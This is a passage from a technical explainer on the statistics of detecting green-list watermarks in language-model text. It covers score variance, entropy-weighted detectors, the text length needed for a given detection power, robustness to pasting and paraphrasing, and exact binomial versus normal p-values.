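At γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, Ceppi and Sanchez measured an average z-score of 6.93 with a standard deviation of 2.07. If every completion had 200 tokens, this average corresponds to a green rate of 46%, far below the ceiling of 71%. The standard deviation is also much larger than the formula for a single text would suggest. If every token of a text has the green rate μ, then K has a variance of Tμ(1−μ). The z-score divides by the standard deviation of unwatermarked text, so its own standard deviation is

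√(μ(1−μ) / (γ(1−γ)))

For μ = 0.46 and γ = 0.25 this is 1.15, and the observed variance is more than three times its square.

This formula gives only the variance within a text, which is how much the score would vary if every text had the same expected green rate. But some prompts lead to open-ended prose and others to lists, quotations or set phrases, so the expected green count differs between texts, and this adds to the variance. To account for the whole excess in 200-token texts, the expected green rate would have to vary between texts with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

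Variation in length probably contributes too, because some completions were shorter than 200 tokens and a shorter text has a lower z-score at the same green rate. Even with δ = 10, which makes almost every free choice green, the standard deviation of z was 4.66.

Repetition also makes z-scores vary more. One of the low-entropy texts from 2023, with a spike entropy of only 0.62, repeated the same few words in a loop. Its z-score was 11.2 because the loop happened to contain mostly green tokens and the test counted every repetition. The five texts with the lowest spike entropy had z-scores from −1.1 to 11.2, while the five with the highest had z-scores from 8.2 to 10.5.

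Variation between texts lowers the test's power. If the Qwen3-8B scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 2.07 implies that about 8% of the texts fall below a threshold of 4, while the single-text value of 1.15 would predict 0.5%. A provider who estimates power from the average green rate alone will therefore overestimate it, and most of the texts the test misses will be code, short answers and other text with little entropy.

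### When to weight the tokens

A text with many near-certain tokens may still contain some for which the model had several plausible options. The plain green count weights both kinds equally, so the near-certain tokens add noise and almost no signal. Whether a detector can improve on the plain count depends on how much the green rates differ between tokens and on what information it has about those rates.

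If every scored token has the same green rate μ > γ, the plain count is the best statistic. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed colours with the watermark divided by their probability without it, is

(μ/γ)^K · ((1−μ)/(1−γ))^(T−K)

The likelihood ratio increases with K, so flagging texts with a high K is equivalent to flagging texts with a high likelihood ratio, and the detector doesn't need to know μ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate has more power. But a detector that can also estimate the entropy at each position has information beyond K.

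Such a detector can give each token a weight w. Let X be 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, as before. Under the null hypothesis, wX has mean γw and variance γ(1−γ)w², so the weighted green count has variance γ(1−γ)Σw², and the weighted z-score is

z = Σw(X − γ) / √(γ(1−γ)Σw²)

With equal weights, this is the January 2023 formula. The weights may depend on the words of the text but not on their colours, because a detector that gave tokens more weight for being green would find watermarks in unwatermarked text too.

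The expected z-score is highest when each token's weight is proportional to its expected surplus, μ − γ. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a text has 50 tokens with a green rate of 85% and 150 with a green rate of 52%. The plain count gives an expected z-score of 2.9. Counting only the 50 tokens with the higher green rate raises it to 4.95, and the best weights raise it to 4.97. Most of the gain comes from ignoring tokens that carry almost no signal, so rough weights are good enough.

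*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the spike entropy minus its minimum as the weight. It compares this with the plain count and with SWEET, an earlier method that counts only tokens above an entropy threshold. The code came from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. All the texts carried the same watermark, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The table gives the power at a false positive rate of 1%.

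| Texts | Plain count | High-entropy tokens only | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval code | 33.1% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| MBPP code | 11.5% | 40.9% | 56.7% |
| News | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

On code, the gain over the plain count is large. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 1% false positive rate means flagging only one or two human-written programs, and the difference between the last two methods is too small to be meaningful. On news, the plain count was already nearly perfect.

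Fernandez and colleagues also found little benefit on prose. They looked for an entropy threshold that would improve detection by more than 5% on at least half of 100 passages from Dickens. Only some of their settings had one, and in those the typical improvement never exceeded 20%. They concluded that the gain was hardly worth the added complexity.

The complexity comes from having to run a language model, which the plain detector doesn't need, to get the next-token probabilities for the entropy weights. Computing those probabilities accurately requires the original prompt. Lu and colleagues replaced the MBPP prompts with one generic prompt and measured the F1 score, which combines the power with the share of flags that are correct. At a false positive rate of 5%, the F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.60, still above the plain count's 0.50. Most people who want to check a text don't have its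 prompt, though a university checking answers to its own exam questions does.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of tokens, since a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the sum. In the example with 50 informative tokens, the best weights reduce the effective number from 200 to about 68. The normal approximation is then less accurate, and the exact distribution is no longer binomial. *TextSeal* (2026) applies entropy weights to a watermark that doesn't use green lists. It handles a similar problem by fitting a skewed gamma distribution to the mean and variance of the weighted sum.

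Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes’ Rule Derived Detector* that weighting tokens by entropy can give too little weight to strong evidence. If red tokens have 95% of the probability at some position, nearly all of it on one token, the entropy is low and an entropy-weighted detector largely ignores whatever appears there. But with δ = 2 the watermark raises the chance of a green token from 5% to 28%, so a green token there is strong evidence of a watermark.

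Their detector therefore scores each token by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A green token scores δ − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)g), and a red token scores −ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)g). At the position just described, a green token scores +1.72 and a red token −0.28. Where green tokens have 95% of the probability, a green token scores only +0.04 and a red token −1.96, because a red token there suggests that the text is not watermarked. On mathematical problems, this scoring raised the power at a false positive rate of 1% from below 60% to above 90%.

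Huang and colleagues prove that no detector has more power than theirs at the same false positive rate, but the proof assumes that unwatermarked texts follow the model's own probabilities for the given prompt. They acknowledge that human writing doesn't. Their score also depends on g, and therefore on the colours of tokens that the writer did not choose. The simple variance formula no longer applies, and the operator has to set the threshold from a sample of unwatermarked text. The plain count is less powerful on code, but its p-value doesn't depend on how well a model imitates human writers.

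*Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) avoids running a model at detection time. It uses training texts to learn a list of tokens that make the test unreliable. If a text fails the ordinary test, the detector removes the listed tokens and, if at least 30 tokens remain, tests those. This is a weighted count in which every weight is 0 or 1. In settings with a weak watermark or low entropy, filtering raised the power from 8–31% to 78–99%.

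Hong and colleagues argue that the z-test remains valid because the removal does not depend on the colours of the text under test, but this is doubtful with a fixed key. Learning which tokens to remove requires the colours of the training texts, and common word combinations have the same colours in every later text. In one of their examples, filtering raised the z-score of a watermarked passage from 1.63 to 6.67 and that of an unwatermarked passage from −0.14 to 1.66. They report that false positives stayed controllable and were often negligible. An operator who uses such a filter should still measure the false positive rate on fresh human writing with the same key, instead of calculating it from the normal distribution.

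## How detection strength grows with text length, from June 2023

Even a weak watermark is detectable in a long enough text, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, while chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. For this reason, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues argued in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (June 2023) for comparing detectors by how much text they need, not by their accuracy at one length.

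### The square-root law

Suppose that each of the T scored tokens is green with probability μ. The expected green count is μT, which is (μ−γ)T more than in unwatermarked text. Dividing this surplus by the standard deviation √(Tγ(1−γ)) gives

expected z = √T · (μ−γ) / √(γ(1−γ))

Doubling the expected score takes four times as much text. The 200-token texts from January 2023 had 159.5 green tokens on average, a green fraction (μ) of 0.7975. At this fraction, with γ = 0.5, the expected score is 4.2 for 50 tokens, 8.4 for 200 and 16.8 for 800.

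In the same experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted the average z-score at lengths from 2 to 200 tokens. With γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a beam search that kept eight candidate continuations, the average passed 5 within 35 tokens. A z-score of 5 at 35 tokens corresponds to a green rate of about 62%.

They also advertised detection from as few as 25 tokens, but this depends heavily on the settings. At γ = 0.25, a 25-token text needs 15 green tokens to reach a z-score of 4. At γ = 0.5 it needs 23, or 92% of the text, which is above the maximum average green fraction of 88% for δ = 2.

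### The length needed for a given power

The June 2023 paper writes the green rate as γ(1+ε), so that ε is the relative surplus of green tokens. Setting the expected score equal to the threshold z then gives

T = z²(1−γ) / (γε²)

At this length, the average watermarked text only just reaches the threshold, so the detector misses about half of them, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they "expect to detect the watermark" after this many tokens.

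A higher power requires a margin above the threshold:

1. The detector flags a text if K is at least γT + z√(Tγ(1−γ)).
2. If the tokens are independent, K in watermarked text is roughly normal, with mean μT and standard deviation √(Tμ(1−μ)).
3. A normal variable has a 90% chance of being above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. For a power of 90%, the threshold has to be at that point. Call this number of standard deviations b.
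4. Setting μT − b√(Tμ(1−μ)) equal to the threshold count and solving for T gives

T = [ (z√(γ(1−γ)) + b√(μ(1−μ))) / (μ−γ) ]²

For a power of 50%, b is 0 and the result is the June 2023 formula. For 99%, b is 2.33.

For γ = 0.5, z = 4 and a power of 90%, μ = 0.7975 gives a numerator of 2 + 1.28 × 0.402 = 2.515. Dividing by 0.2975 gives 8.45, whose square is 71.5, so the text needs about 72 tokens. With μ = 0.55, the numerator is almost the same, 2.638, but the denominator is only 0.05, so the text needs about 2,780 tokens.

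The table also includes a case from 2026. Ceppi and Sanchez report an average score of 5.8 for Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to a green rate of 70.5% if all their completions had 200 tokens.

| Green rate (γ = 0.5, z = 4) | Tokens for 50% power | Tokens for 90% power | Tokens for 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.75% (OPT-1.3B, 2023) | 46 | 72 | 98 |
| 70.5% (Qwen3-8B, 2026) | 96 | 159 | 223 |
| 55% | 1,600 | 2,780 | 3,990 |

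Wang and colleagues derive the same relation between length and power, except that they multiply μ(1−μ) by a constant c. The constant allows for dependence between token colours, assuming that the influence of earlier tokens fades exponentially with distance. Setting c = 2 would raise the first requirement for 90% power only from 72 to 85 tokens, because most of those tokens are needed for the expected z-score to reach the threshold, and c affects only the margin above it.

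### Why longer texts don't rescue every case

These lengths apply to texts with one particular green rate. In a real collection, low-entropy texts need far more tokens than one would calculate from the average green rate.

The January 2023 results show the difference. At 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the power at two thresholds:

| Bias | Power at z = 4 | Power at z = 5 |
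|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| δ = 2 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| δ = 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

By the square-root law, a threshold of 5 at 200 tokens is roughly as hard to reach as a threshold of 4 at 128 tokens, so the last column roughly indicates the power at 128 tokens with the usual threshold. With δ = 1, going from 128 to 200 tokens would raise the power from about a half to about three quarters. With δ = 2, it would reduce the number of missed texts only from 11 to 8 out of 507. Most of the texts still missed have a green rate so close to γ that another 72 tokens make little difference.

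Suppose 95% of a provider's texts have a green rate of 80% and the other 5% have a green rate of 55%. With the average rate of 78.75%, the formula gives a power of 99% at 106 tokens, but the actual power is only about 95% even at 200 tokens, because the detector catches almost none of the weak texts. Reaching 99% takes about 2,340 tokens. Wang and colleagues' constant cannot correct for this, because it represents fluctuations within a text, which average out as the text grows, while differences in green rate between texts do not.

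Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* by estimating power separately for each prompt. They had OPT-1.3B write 4,000 continuations for each of 512 news prompts, with γ = 0.5 and biases of 1, 2 and 5. They applied thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 to texts of 32, 64, 128 and 200 tokens.

The simplest estimate of the power is the share of continuations that the detector flags. Re and colleagues get a more precise estimate from the same texts. After each token, they calculate the chance that the finished text will pass the threshold, assuming that each remaining token is green independently and with the same probability. They then replace the change in this chance at each step with its average over the tokens the model could have chosen there. This removes some of the random variation from sampling tokens,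 and the estimate is still correct on average even if the assumption about the remaining tokens is wrong.

Their result concerns precision, and they don't report how power rises with length. The variance of the estimate was typically 36% lower, so 2,560 continuations were as informative as 4,000 without the method. The typical reduction was 44% where the power was between 0.1% and 50%, but only 3% where it was at least 99%. The length formula assumes that tokens are green independently and at one common rate. If that were true, the method would remove all of the variance. Most of it remained, so real texts depart substantially from that assumption.

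### Text that is only partly watermarked

If only a share r of a text is watermarked, its overall green rate is γ + r(μ−γ). The surplus per token and the expected z-score are both multiplied by r, so the length needed to reach the threshold grows as 1/r². The number of watermarked tokens in a text of that length grows as 1/r. The table uses the power formula with μ = 0.7975, γ = 0.5 and z = 4, and adjusts the variance for the mixture.

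| Watermarked share | Total tokens for 90% power | Watermarked tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 72 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 |
| 25% | 1,230 | 310 |
| 10% | 7,810 | 780 |

More text helps only if the watermarked share stays the same. If someone pastes a watermarked passage into a longer human-written document, the surplus of green tokens stays fixed while the chance fluctuations grow, so the z-score falls. A passage of 150 tokens at this green rate has an expected score of 7.3 alone and 3.6 in a document of 600 tokens. A detector can avoid much of this loss by searching for the passage, but it must then correct for the number of places it tests.

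Editing also weakens the watermark. Suppose an editor without the key replaces a share e of the tokens at random. A token keeps its tendency to be green only if it and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, which has probability (1−e)^(h+1). If the editor replaces a quarter of the tokens, 56% of the surplus of green tokens remains at h = 1 and 24% at h = 4. The edited text must then be about 3 times as long at h = 1, and 18 times as long at h = 4, to have the same expected z-score as the unedited text.

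*Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) has the analyst state the smallest share of the signal assumed to survive editing. It analyses texts of different lengths separately, because watermarked and human documents usually differ in length and detection power depends strongly on length. Length can also carry information about the watermark, since the model ends a text by choosing a special token and the key influences that choice too.

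### Experiments with pasted and rewritten text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested these effects in June 2023, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and h = 1. They reported many results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For unedited text, the AUC was above 0.999 at both 200 and 600 tokens.

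A detector with a high AUC can still have low power at a strict threshold. If the z-scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to an average z-score of 1.8 for watermarked texts. The power is then about 30% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 1.4% at a z-score threshold of 4.

In one experiment, the researchers pasted watermarked text into human-written documents so that it made up a quarter of each document. For 600-token documents, the paper's introduction reports an AUC above 0.95, but its results section reports one below 0.85. The square-root law fits the higher figure better. An AUC of 0.999 at 200 tokens implies an average score of at least 4.4, again assuming normally distributed scores. Reducing the watermarked share to a quarter and tripling the text's length would lower that minimum to 1.9,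 which corresponds to an AUC of 0.91.

In the machine paraphrasing tests, GPT-3.5-turbo and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrote entire texts. This reduced the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens, leaving it above 0.85. At 600 tokens, the AUC was above 0.9.

Paraphrasing weakened detection partly by shortening the texts. GPT-3.5-turbo cut texts of 600 tokens to about 300 on average, which by itself lowers the expected z-score by 29%. The measurements for paraphrases much longer than 300 tokens therefore come from the minority of texts it shortened least. It may also have kept the most original wording in these texts, so the curve could be too favourable at those lengths.

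People removed more of the watermark than either model did. The researchers asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to paraphrase watermarked answers to Reddit questions, trying to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The best performers could win a $100 gift certificate. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, a threshold of z = 4.26, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark in their paraphrases.

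If the average score reached the threshold at 800 tokens, about 31.5% of the tokens in the paraphrases were green, compared with 25% by chance. For a power of 90%, the formula then gives a length of about 1,400 tokens, even if all the writers removed the watermark equally well.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran three detectors that don't rely on a watermark. One searched a database of the model's past outputs, and the other two looked for features typical of machine-written text. When a document was mostly human-written, these detectors improved more slowly with length than the watermark detector, and in some cases they got worse. The database search, for example, has less overall similarity to detect between such a document and any stored output as the document gets longer. With only 10% of the text watermarked, only a version of the watermark test that searches for the highest-scoring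 passage became reliable.

These results all date from 2023, so they don't show how much of a watermark survives rewriting by current models, which can rephrase a text more thoroughly than GPT-3.5-turbo could.

### How fast the p-value falls

The z-score grows slowly with length, but the p-value falls exponentially. The rate depends on the relative entropy between the green rates μ and γ, a measure of how easy it is to tell them apart:

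D = μ ln(μ/γ) + (1−μ) ln((1−μ)/(1−γ))

A text with μT green tokens has a p-value of at most e^(−TD) by the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme counts. The exact p-value is smaller, but by a factor that changes only slowly with length.

With γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.7975, D is 0.189, so roughly every 12 additional tokens divide the p-value by ten. With μ = 0.55, D is 0.0050 and the same reduction takes about 460 tokens. A stricter p-value threshold therefore requires little extra text when the watermark is strong. Lowering the p-value of a typical text from 1% to 0.01% takes about 24 more tokens at the higher green rate, but about 920 at the lower one.

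This agrees with the square-root law. For a small surplus, D is close to (μ−γ)²/(2γ(1−γ)), so TD is about half the square of the expected z-score. Doubling the length raises the z-score by only 41% but doubles the number of zeros in the p-value.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that, in theory, the false positive rate and the miss rate should both fall to zero as texts get longer. With a fixed z-score threshold of 4, only the miss rate falls, while the nominal false positive rate stays at 0.003% at every length. To reduce both, the operator has to raise the threshold for longer texts, for example by requiring that 65% of the tokens be green. At γ = 0.5, that sets the threshold at 4.2 for 200 tokens and 9.5 for 1,000.

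### How fast the miss rate falls

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, prove a bound on the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate for detectors that add up one score per token. They assume that the model's next-token distributions all belong to a specified class, such as those in which no token has more than 99% of the probability. In the limit of long texts, the miss rate falls at least as fast as e^(−RT), where T is the number of tokens and the least favourable distribution in the class determines the error exponent R.

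Li and colleagues calculate R for two other watermarks, Gumbel-max and inverse transform. Their formula can also take the green count as its score. If every token has a green probability of at least μ, the result is

R = γ ln(γ/μ) + (1−γ) ln((1−γ)/(1−μ))

This is the relative entropy with μ and γ exchanged. For γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.7975, R is 0.218.

The exponent gives far too low a miss rate at ordinary lengths. For 200 tokens, e^(−RT) is about 10⁻¹⁹, but the binomial distribution gives a miss rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a threshold of 4, because the threshold is still almost half of the expected score. The observed miss rate was higher still, at 1.6%, because of the low-entropy texts.

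If the class includes distributions in which one token is certain, R is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Distributions close to this are common in practice. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from GPT-3.5-turbo, and in about 30% of them a single token had more than 99% of the probability.

According to another proposition in their paper, if 70% of the positions have an exponent of at least R and the rest have none, the exponent for the whole text is at least 0.7R, which is 0.153 in this example. That bound is too high for the plain green count. If the other 30% of tokens are green at the chance rate, a direct calculation gives about 0.105, because those tokens add noise but no signal.

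### The fewest tokens any watermark needs

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, study the minimum text length at which a watermark can be detected reliably. Suppose a model writes one particular text 10% of the time, and the false positive rate, averaged over keys, must be at most 1% for every possible text. The detector can flag that text under at most 1% of keys, so it can catch at most a tenth of the times the model writes it, however the watermark works. Reliable detection therefore requires the model to spread its output over many texts, each with a probability well below the permitted false positive rate. This is easier when texts are longer and have higher entropy.

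For a more precise answer, they assume that the tokens are independent draws from one distribution with entropy H, and that the watermark is distortion-free, meaning that it leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys. For small H, the number of tokens that the best such watermark needs is proportional to

(ln(1/H) / H) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/miss rate))

The number of tokens needed by earlier methods, among which the paper counts green lists, grows as 1/H², where H is the entropy. If entropy drops from 0.1 to 0.01, these methods need 100 times as many tokens, while the best possible method needs 20 times as many.

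The square-root law explains why green lists need so much text when entropy is low, although the theorem is not about green lists, which change the model's probabilities. Take γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and suppose that one token has 90% of the probability at every position and the rest is spread thinly. The green rate is then 63.6%, and the average text reaches a z-score of 4 after about 215 tokens. If the favoured token has 99%, the green rate is 51.8% and the average text needs about 13,000 tokens. The green rate's excess over γ shrinks almost in proportion to the probability left for other tokens, and the required length grows with the inverse square of that excess.

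Huang and colleagues also compare the average number of tokens needed to detect a watermark in text from Llama-2-7B-chat, at a false positive rate of 2%. The results for the green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks come from an earlier benchmark, Mark My Words.

| Watermark | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel-max | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
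| Huang and colleagues' method | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

The comparison favours the last method because its detector has access to the model and the prompt. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a distortion-free watermark cannot affect which token is picked.

Detecting the green-list watermark took more tokens at higher temperatures, even though entropy was higher. This is probably because a lower temperature strengthened the bias, as it may have done in the January 2023 experiment. At temperature 0, the model picks a green token whenever the highest green logit is within δ of the highest red one.

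## Exact binomial p-values and the error of the normal approximation, from August 2023

The z-test uses the normal curve only to turn the z-score into a p-value, and under the test's own assumptions this approximation is unnecessary. If each of the T scored tokens is green with probability γ, independently of the others, then the green count K follows a binomial distribution exactly, and a computer can calculate the p-value directly from it. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They wanted p-values that stay accurate below one in a million, because a false positive can mean accusing a student of cheating.

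### Calculating the exact p-value

The probability that one particular set of j tokens is green and all the others are red is γ^j(1−γ)^(T−j). Multiplying by the number of ways to choose j tokens out of T gives the probability of exactly j green tokens, and adding up these probabilities from j = k to j = T gives the p-value of a text with k green tokens:

P(K ≥ k) = Σ (T choose j) γ^j (1−γ)^(T−j) = I_γ(k, T−k+1)

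The last expression is the regularized incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software provides. The simple hash gives each token a number between 0 and 1 and colours the token green if that number is below γ, so at least k of the T tokens are green exactly when the kth smallest number is below γ. The kth smallest of T independent, uniformly distributed numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and T−k+1, and I_γ is the probability that it falls below γ.

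Fernandez and colleagues write the left side as the probability of a count above k, but their beta function gives the probability of a count of at least k, which is the correct p-value. Excluding a count of exactly k would halve the p-value for 80 green tokens out of 200 with γ = 0.25. It would also make the p-value zero for a text with only green tokens, since no count can exceed T.

A program should also calculate this probability directly rather than subtract the probability of a lower count from 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 from numbers within about 10⁻¹⁶ of it, and strongly watermarked texts often have p-values much smaller than that.

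### How far off the normal curve is

The table compares the exact binomial and normal-approximation p-values for eight texts. A ratio above 1 means the normal approximation overstates the evidence.

| Green tokens | γ | z-score | Normal p-value | Exact p-value | Exact / normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 100 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 1.2 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
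| 70 of 100 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| 160 of 200 | 0.5 | 8.49 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.2 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.25 | 4.24 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 22 |
| 80 of 200 | 0.25 | 4.90 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
| 28 of 36 | 0.25 | 7.31 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 350 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 0.25 | 10.95 | 3.2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 510 |

With γ = 0.5, the normal p-value is fairly close to the exact binomial p-value for moderate scores and too large for extreme scores. With γ = 0.25, it is too small in every row, sometimes by a factor of hundreds.

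For the passage with 28 green tokens out of 36, Kirchenbauer and colleagues printed a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ in January 2023, based on a slightly higher z-score than the table's. The exact value is about 770 times as large, or one in 22 billion. That is still overwhelming evidence against chance for a single passage, but the printed value would mislead someone planning a large search. Among ten billion unwatermarked passages of this length, the chance of at least one count this high is about 37% using the exact value, but 0.06% using the printed one.

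### Skewness

Most of the error at γ = 0.25 comes from skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. When a quarter of the tokens are green on average, the count has more room to rise above its mean than to fall below it, so its distribution has a longer right tail. The normal curve is symmetric, so it underestimates that tail.

The skewness of K follows from the third moment of a single token. The indicator X is 1−γ above its mean with probability γ, and γ below its mean with probability 1−γ. Its average cubed deviation is therefore

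γ(1−γ)³ − (1−γ)γ³ = γ(1−γ)(1−2γ)

For independent tokens, these third moments add up. Dividing their sum by the cube of the standard deviation gives

skewness = (1−2γ) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The skewness is zero at γ = 0.5, positive for smaller green fractions and negative for larger ones. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, it is 0.082. Its effect on the p-value depends on how far out in the tail the count is. To a first approximation, the exact p-value of a high score is the normal p-value multiplied by 1 + skewness × z³/6. For 200 tokens, this factor is about 1.9 at z = 4 and 2.6 at z = 4.9. An operator who flags texts at the 5% level would hardly notice the error, but it would be noticeable at a false positive rate of one in a million.

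For the same reason, the normal p-value can be less accurate for longer texts. At a fixed z-score, the error shrinks as the text length T grows, because skewness falls as 1/√T. But the z-score of a watermarked text grows as √T, so z³ grows faster than skewness falls. For the two texts in the table with 40% green tokens, the normal p-value is 4.6 times too small at 200 tokens and 510 times too small at 1,000. The larger error does less harm, because at 1,000 tokens both the exact and the normal p-values are small enough to leave no doubt about the verdict.

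### Counting in whole tokens

The second source of error is that the count can only be a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous. If we draw the binomial distribution as a row of bars, each one token wide, the bar for 57 extends from 56.5 to 57.5. The z-test measures the area under the normal curve from 57 upwards, so it leaves out half of that bar. Starting at 56.5 instead, which is called a continuity correction, raises the normal p-value for 57 green tokens out of 100 from 0.081 to 0.097, which matches the exact value.

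The continuity correction is not enough when γ = 0.25. For 80 green tokens out of 200, it raises the normal p-value from 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the exact p-value is three times the corrected one, mostly because the binomial distribution is skewed.

At γ = 0.5 the binomial distribution is not skewed, but its tails are thinner than those of the normal curve. For example, a text of 16 tokens cannot have 17 green ones, but the normal curve gives some probability to such counts. The thinner tails make the normal p-value too large, while the missing half-bar makes it too small. The first effect is stronger for 16 green tokens out of 16 and the second for 70 out of 100, although both texts have a z-score of exactly 4.

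Discreteness also affects the exact test, but it can only make the false positive rate lower than the chosen threshold, not higher. Suppose an operator flags 16-token texts at a p-value of 1% or less, with γ = 0.5. Thirteen green tokens have an exact p-value of 1.06%, so a text needs 14 to be flagged, and the true false positive rate is 0.2%. The gaps between possible p-values are smaller for longer texts but don't disappear. Fernandez and colleagues expected the p-values of unwatermarked texts to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but this can be only roughly true for p-values calculated from a count. In their texts of 256 tokens with γ = 0.25, the most likely count has a probability of almost 6%.

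### What a threshold of 4 really allows

The next table shows the combined effect on the false positive rate at the usual threshold of z = 4. It gives the exact number of false positives per million unwatermarked texts, still assuming independent tokens. The normal curve predicts 32 in every case.

| Scored tokens | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 215 | 458 |
| 50 | 12 | 123 | 285 |
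| 200 | 25 | 62 | 186 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 48 | 80 |

When the text is short and the green fraction is small, the test's false positive rate can be seven or fourteen times the advertised one. These rates are still far below 1%, so the error would matter little in a first screening, though it would be a problem for a provider who has promised a specific rate.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report the same problem with real text in an appendix to their paper on the reliability of watermarks. They measured which z-score threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1% at different text lengths. The normal approximation gives 3.09, but the measured threshold was closer to 4 for short texts. For longer texts, it settled near 3.09 once the detector ignored repeated n-grams.

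The binomial distribution explains why short texts need a higher z-score threshold even if their tokens are independent. With γ = 0.25, a 10-token text needs 8 green tokens for an exact p-value below 0.1%, which is a z-score of 4.02. A 25-token text needs 14, a z-score of 3.58. At 1,000 tokens, the required score is 3.21. No single z-score threshold gives the same false positive rate at every length, but a threshold on the exact p-value keeps the rate within the chosen limit, provided the tokens are independent.

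The exact test is only slightly less powerful than the normal approximation. For a false positive rate of one in a million on 200-token texts with γ = 0.25, the threshold is 80 green tokens under the normal approximation and 82 under the binomial distribution. The exact test also takes little compute and needs only K, T and γ, which the detector already has. There is therefore little reason to use the normal p-value for an individual text, although the z-score is still a convenient summary and the formulas for power and length are still good approximations.

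### Is the z-test unsuitable for watermarks?

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim, in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, that the z-test is too imprecise to detect watermarks and can wrongly flag human writing. Their watermark, DiPmark, also favours green tokens but leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged on average over keys.

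Their example is a text with 57 green tokens out of 100 and γ = 0.5. The z-test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so it would flag the text at a false positive rate of 10%. Their own method gives 0.37 and would not flag it, and they conclude that the z-test is wrong.

But 0.37 is the Chernoff bound e^(−TD) from the discussion of text length, not the exact p-value. D is the relative entropy between the observed green share and γ, here 0.00983, so the bound is e^(−0.983) = 0.37. This bound is never smaller than the exact p-value, which is 0.097. That is much closer to the z-test's answer and also below 10%, so an exact test would flag the text too.

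Wu and colleagues also plot both p-values for texts of 200 tokens and point out that the z-test's is always lower. This is weak evidence about the z-test's accuracy, because exact p-values would also be lower than the bound unless every token is green, in which case they equal it.

Their method is valid but conservative. For 80 green tokens out of 200 with γ = 0.25, the bound is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the exact p-value, while the normal approximation is 4.6 times too small. The bound has the larger error, but it overestimates the p-value, which makes false accusations less likely and lowers power. In a case study with GPT-4, the researchers required about 122 green tokens in 200 for a nominal false positive rate of 1%, and detected 97 of 100 watermarked texts. Under the binomial distribution, 117 green tokens would have been enough, and the true false positive rate at 122 is only 0.11%.

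They also ran both tests on 500 unwatermarked texts of about 260 tokens, and the z-test flagged more of them than it should have. To check whether the normal approximation caused this, we can calculate how many texts each test should flag if the tokens are independent. The table gives these counts for γ = 0.5, the value in their other detection experiments.

| Nominal false positive rate | z-test, expected | z-test, observed | Bound, expected | Bound, observed |
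|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 56 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 5% | 24 | 34 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 5.4 | 12 | 0.6 | 4 |

The expected numbers of flagged texts for the z-test come from the binomial distribution, so they already include the error of the normal approximation. At the 1% level, that error raises the expected number only from 5 to 5.4, whereas the test flagged 12. If tokens were independent, the test would flag 12 or more texts only about 1% of the time.

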